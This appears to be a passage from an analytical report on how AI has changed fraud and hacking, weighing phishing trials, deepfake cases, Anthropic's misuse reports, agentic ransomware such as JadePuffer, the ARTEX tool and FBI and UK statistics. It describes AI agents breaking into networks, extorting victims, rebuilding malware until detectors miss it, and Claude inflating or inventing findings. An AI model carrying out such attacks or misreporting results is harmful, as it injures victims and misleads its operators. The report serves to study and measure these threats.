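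Other companies report much higher numbers. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* covers a report by the software company Kaseya, which cites industry research that found AI in 83% of phishing emails and 40% of business email compromise. Estimates for roughly the same year thus range from under 5% to 83%, and no single figure deserves much weight. But in the sources that give both figures, AI is more common in bulk email, so the order of adoption is considerably better supported than the size of the gap.

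### Do AI-written emails work better?

Researchers can test how well phishing emails work by sending harmless ones and counting who clicks. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an early trial, sent emails to 112 people. GPT's emails drew more clicks than generic phishing but clearly fewer than emails written by people following an expert's rules.

In 2024, some of the same researchers tried again with better models, 101 volunteers and a tool that could research its targets (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*). The tool searched the web for information about 51 of the volunteers, built a profile of each and wrote an email about the person's own projects and interests. The researchers could correct the emails to 26 of these people and left the other 25 to the AI. The remaining volunteers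 received either a generic email or one written by a human expert. The AI's emails did as well as the expert's, with or without corrections.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial to compare all four combinations of human or AI writing and generic or personal content. It targeted 7,741 employees of a German university. Given only an email address, small models running on the researchers' own hardware searched for the person, summarized the results, chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. A senior researcher wrote another 100 personal emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

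| Trial | People | Generic email | AI-written email | Expert or hand-tailored email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* | 112 | 19–28% clicked | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% (personal) | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | about 4% | 10% (personal) | 24% |

The tie in the second trial is weaker evidence than it looks. Each group had about 25 people, so the AI's true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The expert wrote one invitation to a research project that would suit many academics, rather than researching each recipient. A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who got those emails, 72% clicked, compared with about 5 of the other 13, or 38%. The volunteers had also signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", which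 makes clicking more natural than it would be at work.

In the third trial, a human clearly beat the AI. The human's 24% click rate is based on 99 delivered emails, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 17%, still well above the AI's 10%. But the researchers used models with at most 14 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side test, and better models have probably narrowed the gap since. The staff had also received a warning that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every click rate.

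### What bulk and targeted crime gained per message

AI did not improve generic phishing in the third trial. GPT-4o's generic email got 3.7% of recipients to click, and the human-written one got 4.1%. Each figure comes from a single message, and the human message resembled ones the university had used in earlier training. Still, the result suggests that better prose alone doesn't help bulk phishers much. AI's main advantage for bulk email may be getting past filters, which this part of the trial couldn't measure because the university deliberately let all the emails through.

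Personalization increased clicks, but by less than the published figures suggest. Czybik and colleagues report a 2.74-fold increase, while *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the research institute behind the trial, gives 2.4. Both figures come from comparing different groups of people. The personalized emails went only to employees with information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to employees without any. As a check, about 600 people with online information received a generic email, and they clicked about 5.9% of the time. The AI's personalized emails had about 1.8 times that click rate.

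The benefit also depended on how much information the AI found. Employees with small or medium-sized profiles clicked on 12% to 13% of personal emails. Those with the largest profiles clicked on only 6.3%, barely more than the 5% to 6% of generic emails they clicked on. The researchers found that models given a lot of material paraphrased it and used fewer of its concrete details. People with large profiles may also get more unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them. Either way, the AI helped least against prominent people, whom targeted attackers are most likely to choose.

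Writing by hand still makes sense for an offender when an extra click is worth more than it costs. The AI's emails cost about $0.03 each. The seven minutes a person spends on each email cost about $4 at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use, and about $0.26 at their global average of $2.25. For every 100 targets, the human gets 14 more clicks than the AI, so each additional click costs about $28 at the US wage or $1.60 at the global one. A crew hoping to redirect a $50,000 payment would pay that. A crew that sells stolen passwords for a few dollars might not, and it also has far more potential targets than it could write to by hand.

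Offenders seem to have moved into this middle ground, as Carlini and colleagues predicted. Phishing emails now frequently include job roles, reporting lines and social media activity, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026). AI has therefore probably added more per message to personalized phishing than to generic spam. No trial has tested whether the same is true of business email compromise, where success means a transfer of money rather than a click.

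### Can personalized phishing pay for itself?

Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. In their model, an email's expected revenue is the click rate, multiplied by the chance that a click leads to money, multiplied by the payoff. They assume a payoff of $136. Nobody has good data on how often clicks lead to money, so they borrow rates from legitimate online marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%. An AI-written email then brings in

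0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72

and costs 5 cents plus a minute of someone's time.

The comparison with generic phishing is misleading because the model includes the cost of 15 minutes of labor for every generic email, while a real spammer writes one message and sends it to millions of people. Without that cost, the model's generic email would bring in about 37 cents, or 46,000 times as much as an email in Herley's spam campaign. Click rates among student volunteers and conversion rates from legitimate shops evidently can't be applied to bulk crime.

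The model is more useful for estimating how large a campaign must be to recover the cost of building the tool. The researchers estimate that building it took 260 hours, worth $16,120, and that an offender with low wages would break even after emailing 9,878 people. At the 10% click rate found in the larger trial, instead of 54%, the offender would have to email about 69,000. At the paper's lowest conversion rate, 0.6%, the offender would lose a little on every email and never recover the cost. Since breaking even can take so many emails, a small crew would do better to rent such a tool than to build one, so automated personalization may spread mainly through cybercrime-as-a-service.

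Defenders can automate too. In the same paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones, and screening 1,000 emails with an LLM cost $3 to $9. Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a system that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

### Cloned faces and voices

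Deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice, may spread in the opposite order from text. Cidon expects criminals to use them first in expensive attacks that justify the extra time, such as a call to a finance officer from a fake boss. A convincing call needs recordings of a particular person and a victim who knows that person, so criminals can reuse little of the preparation for the next target.

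The best-known case involved Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer, and suspected phishing. A video call with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues then reassured the employee, who made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake.

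The fraudsters could hardly have managed this impersonation without AI, because no accomplice could have passed for several of the victim's colleagues at once. AI therefore helped them much more with this step than it helps a spammer by correcting grammar. The fraudsters still had to know whom to approach and have accounts ready to receive the money.

One spectacular success is almost no evidence of how common such calls are. If 1 attempt in 10 succeeds and 1 victim in 5 goes public, a single public case corresponds to about 50 attempts. If only 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it corresponds to about 5,000. Cidon calls the reports of criminal deepfakes "mostly anecdotal" and notes that technology companies hold most of the data and victims are often too embarrassed to come forward. In Sivesind's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* (2026), Hoxhunt's chief executive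 describes deepfakes as real but "still rare and highly targeted". Hoxhunt sells training against ordinary phishing, which may give it a reason to play down deepfakes, but security companies usually have more to gain from exaggerating a new threat.

Voice cloning is the form of AI impersonation most likely to reach ordinary families. Cidon told TechRepublic in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that it had recently become very cheap, and he expects impersonation to become more effective once attackers adopt it widely. One obvious use is the "grandparent scam", in which a caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble. Hanging up and calling the grandchild on a known number protects against this scam no matter how good the imitation is.

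### Forged identity checks

Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges let customers open an account by uploading an identity document and a selfie. These checks are much easier to fool than a colleague, because the reviewer has never met the customer and an offender who fails can try another bank. In February 2024, the news site 404 Media paid the site OnlyFake $15 for a realistic image of a fake ID and used it to pass the identity check at OKX, a large cryptocurrency exchange. OnlyFake said it made its images with neural networks, though that may have been partly marketing.

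The US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, warned in November 2024 that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly altered or AI-generated identity documents. Banks can report only the fakes they notice, and they may have started looking harder, so the reports can't show how many accounts criminals have opened with deepfakes.

Forged identities are useful in both bulk and targeted fraud, because an account opened under a fake name can receive a diverted company payment or the proceeds of many small thefts. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming a core tool in cybercrime, Anthropic warns* lists synthetic identity operations among the misuse of its own models that Anthropic found in 2025. If the forgeries keep working, they could help high-volume thieves more than better emails can, since people willing to receive and move stolen money are harder to find than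 stolen passwords.

### Employees who can't do the job

For years, North Korea has placed IT workers in foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the state. This is an especially laborious form of impersonation, since the worker has to keep up the act for months. In 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 discovered that it had hired one when his new laptop began loading malware. He had used a stolen US identity and an AI-altered stock photo, and he had passed four video interviews.

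AI also does the work that impostors are hired to do. In its August 2025 misuse report, Anthropic described North Korean workers who held technical jobs at large companies but seemed unable to write code, fix errors or even communicate professionally without Claude. Workers used to need years of training, which limited how many the regime could place, and Anthropic argues that AI has removed this limit.

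This seems to conflict with the evidence from forums, where novices got little out of AI coding tools. Employees, however, get defined tasks, an existing program to work on and colleagues who catch mistakes, all of which novices on forums lack. Anthropic also saw only the workers' conversations with Claude. The workers may be able to do some of what they asked Claude for alone, and their employers' assessments would be better evidence of how well the work was done.

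The scheme was profitable before ChatGPT. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, kept company laptops running in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. US prosecutors found that she had helped them get jobs at more than 300 US companies from 2020 to 2023, which brought in about $17 million. AI can write the workers' code and their messages to the boss, but each new job still requires an identity that passes a background check and somewhere to send the laptop.

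## What has AI changed in hacking for ransom and espionage?

AI now lets one hacker attack dozens of organizations at once, which used to take a team. There is much less evidence that it has made hackers richer.

The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which can examine how attackers used its Claude models. Researchers who study forums rarely see an attack from the inside. But Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, can't see what attackers do without Claude, and promotes Claude as a tool for defenders.

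### One extortionist, 17 organizations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole organizations' data and threatened to release it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal break in and move through networks, disguised malicious software, and extracted and sorted the data. It then used the victims' financial records to suggest a ransom and wrote each victim a tailored note. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. In a group like Conti, access brokers, affiliates, programmers and negotiators would have divided this work.

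The criminal was probably not a beginner, because they gave Claude a file of their preferred methods. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one "sophisticated actor" could now do what had taken a team, and that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to an excerpt on the security site OODA Loop. Anthropic later described the same case more modestly in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), where the break-ins start from already compromised remote-access systems and people remain "very much in the loop".

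Carlini and colleagues had predicted this kind of tailored extortion in May 2025, but thought it was probably still too expensive. Attackers can more easily afford it against organizations than against individuals. Even at $1,000 per victim, the computing would have cost little more than 1% of the smallest demand. Anthropic doesn't report whether any victims paid.

The August report also describes a seller in Britain who offered ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200 on Dread and other forums but apparently couldn't write or repair the code without Claude. Anthropic considered the kits capable but gave no figures for sales or victims.

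### An espionage campaign against 30 organizations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking group that it describes as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group was attacking roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

The operators were skilled and well funded. They built software that divided an attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. They relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools for the attacks themselves.

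People chose the targets. Claude mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and worked out how to exploit them. Once a person approved, it broke in, collected passwords, moved through the network and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. A person made the final decision on what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person was involved for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours to extract a database, while a person was involved for five to twenty minutes.

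In its August report, Anthropic described another Chinese operator, who used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese targets and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. Claude mainly augmented that operator's work as an adviser, programmer and analyst, whereas in the September campaign AI replaced people in most of the technical tasks.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If people do only the remaining 10% to 20%, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller because people had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including passwords that didn't work. Anthropic also couldn't see any work that people did without Claude, and the group seems to have handed its access to other teams after the break-ins.

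The 80% to 90% figure is the easiest part of the account to dispute. Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and doesn't explain how it weighed a thousand automated checks against one decision about whom to attack. Anthropic also names no victims and publishes no technical traces that other investigators could look for. The basic claim that the campaign was automated is better supported. At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second, faster than any person could type. Older hacking tools are fast too, but they can't read a database and decide which records a spy would want.

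### A ransom that nobody could usefully pay

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud-security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware attack that an LLM ran from start to finish. An AI agent entered a poorly protected server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and then attacked a second server, which held a production database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. None of its techniques were new. The best evidence that no person was typing is the agent's speed. When a login failed, it found the cause and fixed it within 31 seconds.

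The attack was incompetent as extortion. The agent displayed the decryption key once but never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The payment address in the ransom note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so the LLM may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, so Sysdig can't rule out that the operator chose it. The agent's code also included a claim that the deleted data had been backed up, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

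*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who points out that a person still directed the agent and that the mistakes look like an amateur's. People may have done more of the work than Sysdig's headline suggests, because Sysdig doesn't know where the agent got the password for the second server. Some coverage may also overstate how complete the attack was. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* says the AI negotiated with the victim, but Sysdig describes only a note.

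Later that July, the same attacker returned to the first server with a custom program that encrypts about 180 types of file, many of them used to store AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. The attacker had evidently improved its tools. But in its account of the first attack, Sysdig mentions planted text and a "jail" that captured files, which suggests that the server was a decoy, in which case the second attack may have harmed nobody.

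Incompetent ransomware attacks could also reduce what other gangs earn. Victims whose files are encrypted pay because they expect to get them back. If amateurs with AI agents often destroy the data, victims will have less reason to pay anyone, including gangs that do restore files.

### Students, activists and a free attack tool

Reports of similar attacks became more common in mid-2026. Axios describes a lone hacker who used AI to complete a cloud attack in 72 hours, when it would normally have taken weeks. It also describes a fraud against Mexican financial organizations that relied partly on AI-generated malware.

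Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026, which the company says are not typical misuse. In one, AI agents did nearly all of the work for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective, who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

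A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates had AI search for unknown software flaws around the clock. One part of that search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A lone French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, news organizations and think tanks.

| Case | Who ran it | Organizations targeted | Known break-ins | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
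| Data extortion, 2025 | One criminal | Not reported | Possibly 17 or more | Ransom |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | State-sponsored group | About 30 | "A handful" | Intelligence |
| Russian espionage, 2025–26 | Suspected state operator | More than 20 | At least 8 | Intelligence |
| Chinese-speaking group, 2025–26 | Group including two students | About 50 | At least 3 | Mainly intelligence |
| European political targets, 2026 | One activist | 42 | At least 14 | Exposing opponents |
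| JadePuffer, first attack | Apparently a novice | 1 production server | 1 | Ransom |

The success rates don't measure how much AI helped, because nobody knows how many organizations the same people would have broken into without it. The rates also depend on how closely Anthropic could follow each case.

The FBI's warnings in late 2026 focused more on unskilled attackers. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) describes a free program that uses an LLM to carry out the stages of a break-in. The developer released ARTEX in July for authorized security tests, and attackers were using it by August. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several organizations at once, and that some intruders gained high-level access in under three hours. Attackers used it to steal personal information about about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

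Stanton writes that another ARTEX attack, which involved a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customer systems. But the FBI's text, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those systems.

By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed online. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, and there are probably more panels that researchers can't see. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

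The FBI's December 5 notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks. (The Trump administration has told agencies to call AI "super intelligence.") *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Such attacks are therefore no longer isolated, but their share of all intrusions can't be estimated from this evidence.

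### Is AI replacing hackers or creating new ones?

The best-supported finding is that AI lets a capable person do the work of a team. The 2025 extortionist and the French-speaking activist each handled more victims than one person could have managed by hand. Anthropic found that people generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they had stolen.

There is little sign that criminal groups have used AI to cut staff, and they may have little reason to. The two Conti teams in the leaked budget cost about $121,000 a month for 68 people. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) gives an average ransom demand of $602,400 for July to September. If a victim paid that in full and the group kept 20%, it would get about $120,000, almost enough to pay both teams for a month. The figures are years apart, and victims often negotiate the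 ransom down. Still, a successful group has more to gain from a few extra ransoms than from a smaller payroll.

Skilled people may be hard to find even when a group can afford them. ZeroFox, a security company, judges that a shortage of expertise has very likely been the main limit on ransomware supply for years. AI can ease that shortage without putting anyone out of work.

AI has also helped some novices enter this kind of hacking, so far with poor results. Novices on forums got little from AI coding tools because they couldn't tell what was wrong with the code. An agent can partly solve this problem by running the code, reading the error message and trying again. But it can only respond to errors it detects. If it doesn't save a decryption key, for example, no error message appears, and a novice doesn't know to check.

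*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop malware or other tools for an attack. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Most attackers were therefore still using AI for preparation, and the largely automated attacks were exceptions.

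The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second, partly because more people with low or moderate skill used Claude during live attacks. Better detection may also have contributed.

An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. We would expect this if Claude made up for missing skills. But the score measures how worrying an account looks, and an attacker can look worrying without ever collecting a ransom.

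### More victims, fewer payments

Ransomware groups named more victims in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Check Point, a security company, counted 2,830 on the groups' websites (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). Comparitech, a research and review company, counted 2,627, 61% more than a year earlier. For August alone, Check Point counted 1,042 and the security company NCC counted 1,073 (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*).

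The close agreement shows that the companies are counting much the same claims, but those claims come from criminals. Victims had confirmed only 247, or 9%, of the attacks Comparitech counted. Some groups also post old cases. One group, DeadLock, listed most of its victims in a single batch in July, and many had apparently been attacked earlier.

The count can also rise without more attacks if fewer victims pay, because groups usually name the victims who refuse. But this can't plausibly explain the whole increase. For a constant number of attacks to produce 61% more names, the share of victims who pay would have had to fall from 38% to zero in a year.

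The number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 in one quarter, and 42 of them had never named a victim before. The ten most active groups accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% at the start of the year. Cheaper expertise should produce this pattern, because it would let small groups manage without a large staff. But police action and quarrels can also produce it by breaking up large groups. LockBit, for example, lost affiliates to rivals after a police operation in 2024. Coker mentions AI only as a possible explanation for the surge, and the counts don't record which attackers used it.

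The 107 groups outside the top ten named an average of about 13 victims each over the quarter. The extortionist described by Anthropic may have reached 17 in a month. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that one person with an AI agent can attack as many organizations as a typical small gang.

More victims don't necessarily mean more money. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes a method that the group Cl0p developed in 2021. Cl0p buys a previously unknown flaw in widely used business software, copies data from as many users of the software as possible, and extorts each of them. Coveware, which helps ransomware victims respond, estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first campaign. That campaign hit more than 100 organizations and probably earned tens of millions of dollars, while the flaw reportedly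 cost a few hundred thousand. By late 2025, when Cl0p was running its fifth such campaign, the method had become less effective.

Cl0p could therefore already steal from a hundred organizations at once without an LLM. By 2025 it lacked victims willing to pay, much as password thieves lack money mules. If a quarter of victims still paid, the chance that all 17 of the extortionist's victims refused would be under 1%. If the rate had fallen to an illustrative 5%, the chance would be 42%.

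AI could make victims more likely to pay by finding the most damaging material in stolen data, which is what the extortionist used it for. No published figures compare payments after AI-written demands with payments after ordinary ones. Such a comparison would be better evidence of how much attackers profit from AI than any count of victims.

### Why states could move first

The most automated of Anthropic's 2025 cases was an espionage campaign, perhaps because a spy agency doesn't need anyone to pay. It can value a document it could never sell, and it can spend years of salaries on an attack system before it produces anything useful. A handful of successes in 30 attempts may be an excellent result if one of them gets into the right government ministry.

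AI also helps with the final stage of espionage, reading the stolen documents. Analysts can read only so many, but Claude sorted the material by likely value, so the operators could collect more without hiring more analysts. An LLM can also sort the files criminals steal from a company, but it helps them much less with their final stage because it can't make the company pay.

The Russian operator in Anthropic's 2026 report used AI agents to reduce the work of sustaining attacks. When a security product detected the operator's malware, the agents automatically modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Previously, attackers needed skilled workers to build new tools after detection. If agents can do that work, defenders have to do more to cause the same delay.

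Exposure of a state's hacking can reveal what its government is interested in and cause a diplomatic dispute, risks that many criminals can ignore. Groups that attack through an American company's AI service risk giving that company a record of their targets and methods, as the Chinese group did. A state with its own computers and engineers can avoid this by running an open-weight model, if the model is good enough.

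Anthropic says cheaper attacks make "previously marginal targets viable" for criminals, which is close to Herley's view of the economics. The ARTEX warnings fit this view. The FBI says attackers use the tool against supplier portals, old services and other neglected systems.

### Which models attackers can reach

Attackers don't necessarily use the strongest models. Anthropic studied the hacking abilities of its most capable model before offering it widely, and put extra safeguards on its top models. All the hacking cases in its 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with the more powerful Fable and Mythos models. The restrictions may have worked, although Anthropic could have missed some misuse.

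Criminals evidently expect better models to be worth some effort to obtain. A Russian-speaking group that had earlier sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one company's stolen data began attacking AI companies, partly to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all of them failed.

Most attackers have to choose between using a monitored service and running a model themselves. In July 2026, Walton told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models took considerable expertise and computing power to run. The company behind a monitored service can ban an attacker and warn the victims, but it doesn't always do so quickly. The French-speaking activist operated for a month using access stolen from Anthropic's customers. When access is stolen, someone else also pays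 for the computing, so even a wasteful agent costs the attacker almost nothing.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, though Axios reported in July that they were closing the gap in hacking ability. A developer can't ban an attacker who has downloaded its model, so the developer's main chance to limit misuse is before release. For example, it could leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data, but anyone who downloads the model can train it further, perhaps on the missing material.

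Attackers also need software that turns a model into an agent, and such software has spread quickly. The Chinese group had its own system in September 2025, and ARTEX was free to download ten months later. As open-weight models improve and become easier to run, attackers will have less reason to use a service that can ban them. Companies such as Anthropic could then detect fewer attacks even as the total number rises.

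## Do crime statistics show which segment has grown because of AI?

No published series yet shows which segment has grown because of AI. In the United States, investment fraud has added more to losses than any other online crime, and its victims lose more money in cases that mention AI. But several of the increases began before ChatGPT was released, and no official series includes an estimate of what criminals would have earned without AI.

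### What the FBI counted in 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims of online crime. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of about $20.9 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Cyber-enabled fraud made up about 85% of those losses, and hacking and other offenses made up the rest.

The FBI also published its first count of complaints that mention AI. These 22,364 complaints made up 2.2% of the total, and their $893 million in losses made up 4.3% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses and business email compromise for $30.3 million.

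| Crime type | Losses in 2025 | Change since 2023 | Share of complaints mentioning AI | Share of losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | +89% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | +3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Tech-support fraud | $2.13 billion | +131% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | +42% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
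| Government impersonation | $798 million | +102% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Fake jobs | $363 million | +417% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | −46% | 0.4% | 0% |

Romance baiting probably falls mostly under investment fraud in these figures, not under romance fraud.

The crimes in which victims mention AI most are not always the ones that grew fastest. Losses to tech-support fraud and government impersonation more than doubled in two years, but only about 1% of those losses involved a mention of AI. Even if AI had caused the entire $632 million, that would explain only 15% of the $4.1 billion increase in investment fraud losses since 2023.

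### What a mention of AI measures

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it contains any reference to AI. The label therefore misses scams in which the victim didn't notice the AI, and it can include scams that used none. For example, a complaint that mentions a fake trading robot "powered by AI" would count even if the fraudster wrote every message by hand.

The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in total investment losses shows that many victims don't realize how much scammers use AI. But the gap would look the same if scammers rarely used AI. Better evidence comes from Operation Level Up, an FBI program that warns people who are paying into cryptocurrency investment scams. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 victims, and 78% of them didn't know the investment was a scam. People who file complaints know they were scammed, but they may still not know whether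 a person or a program wrote the messages.

If one in ten victims noticed the AI and mentioned it, the 7.3% would imply that AI played a part in about 73% of investment-fraud losses. If half did, the share would be about 15%.

Business email compromise offers a rough check on how often victims notice AI. By April 2025, AI was writing about 14% of the fraudulent business emails that Barracuda caught, but only 135 of the FBI's 24,768 complaints about this crime mentioned AI. If the emails that succeeded were AI-written as often as the ones Barracuda caught, only about one in 26 victims of AI-written emails mentioned AI. If investment-fraud victims mentioned it as rarely, the 6.0% of their complaints that did so would imply that AI was involved in more than 150% of cases, which is impossible. Either these victims notice AI much more often, perhaps because they see deepfaked celebrities in advertisements,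 or many of them mention it for some other reason. The difference between 7% and 1% therefore can't show which crime uses more AI.

People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Scammers may use less AI against older people, or older people may be less likely to recognize it.

Even a perfect count of the scams that used AI wouldn't measure the losses AI caused. Suppose that scams using AI take a share a of all losses, and that AI multiplied what those scams earn by u. The share of losses that AI caused is then

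a × (1 − 1/u)

If half of all losses came from scams that used AI, and AI raised those scams' earnings by 10%, then AI caused about 4.5% of all losses. If AI multiplied their earnings by 4.5, it caused about 39% of all losses. Both figures are too high if some victims would otherwise have lost the same money to another scammer.

### Why ransomware looks so small

Ransomware victims reported only $32 million in losses to the FBI, and none of the 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI listed a loss. The FBI's figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of hiring specialists to repair the damage. Some victims don't state a loss, and others aren't counted because they report directly to an FBI field office. A few large reports could explain why the total fell from $60 million in 2023 to $12 million in 2024 and then rose to $32 million, while the number of complaints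 increased steadily.

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found about $820 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone did more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, three times the ransom total. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* reports that the casino company MGM refused to pay a ransom and still estimated its costs at over $100 million.

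Ransom payments were already high before ChatGPT. Based on figures in IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story*, they totaled about $983 million in 2021, $567 million in 2022 and $1.1 billion in 2023. In 2025, claimed attacks rose by 50%, but payments fell by 8%. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* notes that Chainalysis may eventually raise the 2025 total above $900 million, which would turn the fall into a rise of about 1%. On either figure, attackers earned less than in 2021. AI may have helped them attack more organizations, but their total income shows no sign of it.

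### Did the growth begin before ChatGPT?

If AI were the main cause of a crime's growth, the crime should have grown faster after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, publishes comparable figures by type of scam from 2020 onward, using data from banks rather than public complaints. The table combines the FBI's total with figures from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

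| Series | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly change, 2020–22 | Yearly change, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses reported to the FBI | $4.2 billion | $10.3 billion | $20.9 billion | +57% | +27% |
| UK romance scams, cases | 2,325 | 3,649 | 6,335 | +25% | +20% |
| UK investment scams, losses | £109 million | £114 million | £222 million | +2% | +25% |
| UK remote purchases with stolen cards, cases | 2.42 million | 2.22 million | 3.20 million | −4% | +13% |
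| UK fake-boss and invoice scams, losses | £74 million | £63 million | £47 million | −8% | −9% |

Losses reported to the FBI grew faster in percentage terms before ChatGPT than after it. This is weak evidence against a large effect of AI. The pandemic moved much of life online in 2020 and 2021, so growth might have slowed even more without AI. In dollars, the yearly increase was similar in both periods, at $3.1 billion before ChatGPT and $3.5 billion after.

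British romance scams also rose at about the same rate before and after. Two other British series fit the timing of an AI effect better. Investment-scam losses fell to £108 million in 2023 and then doubled in two years, and remote purchases with stolen cards jumped in 2024. But the average investment-scam case cost £14,873 in 2025 and the average stolen-card purchase case cost £132, so timing alone doesn't favor either high-volume crime or crimes that take a lot from each victim.

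Both increases have other possible causes. UK Finance says that fraudulent advertisements and social media posts are driving investment scams. It also warns that victims can take years to realize they have been scammed, so many of the cases in the 2025 figures may have begun well before that year. It attributes much of the card fraud to criminals who trick people into revealing the one-time codes that confirm a payment. AI could help with these methods, but fraudsters also used them without it. The number of remote purchases with stolen cards had already risen by 68% between 2016 and 2020.

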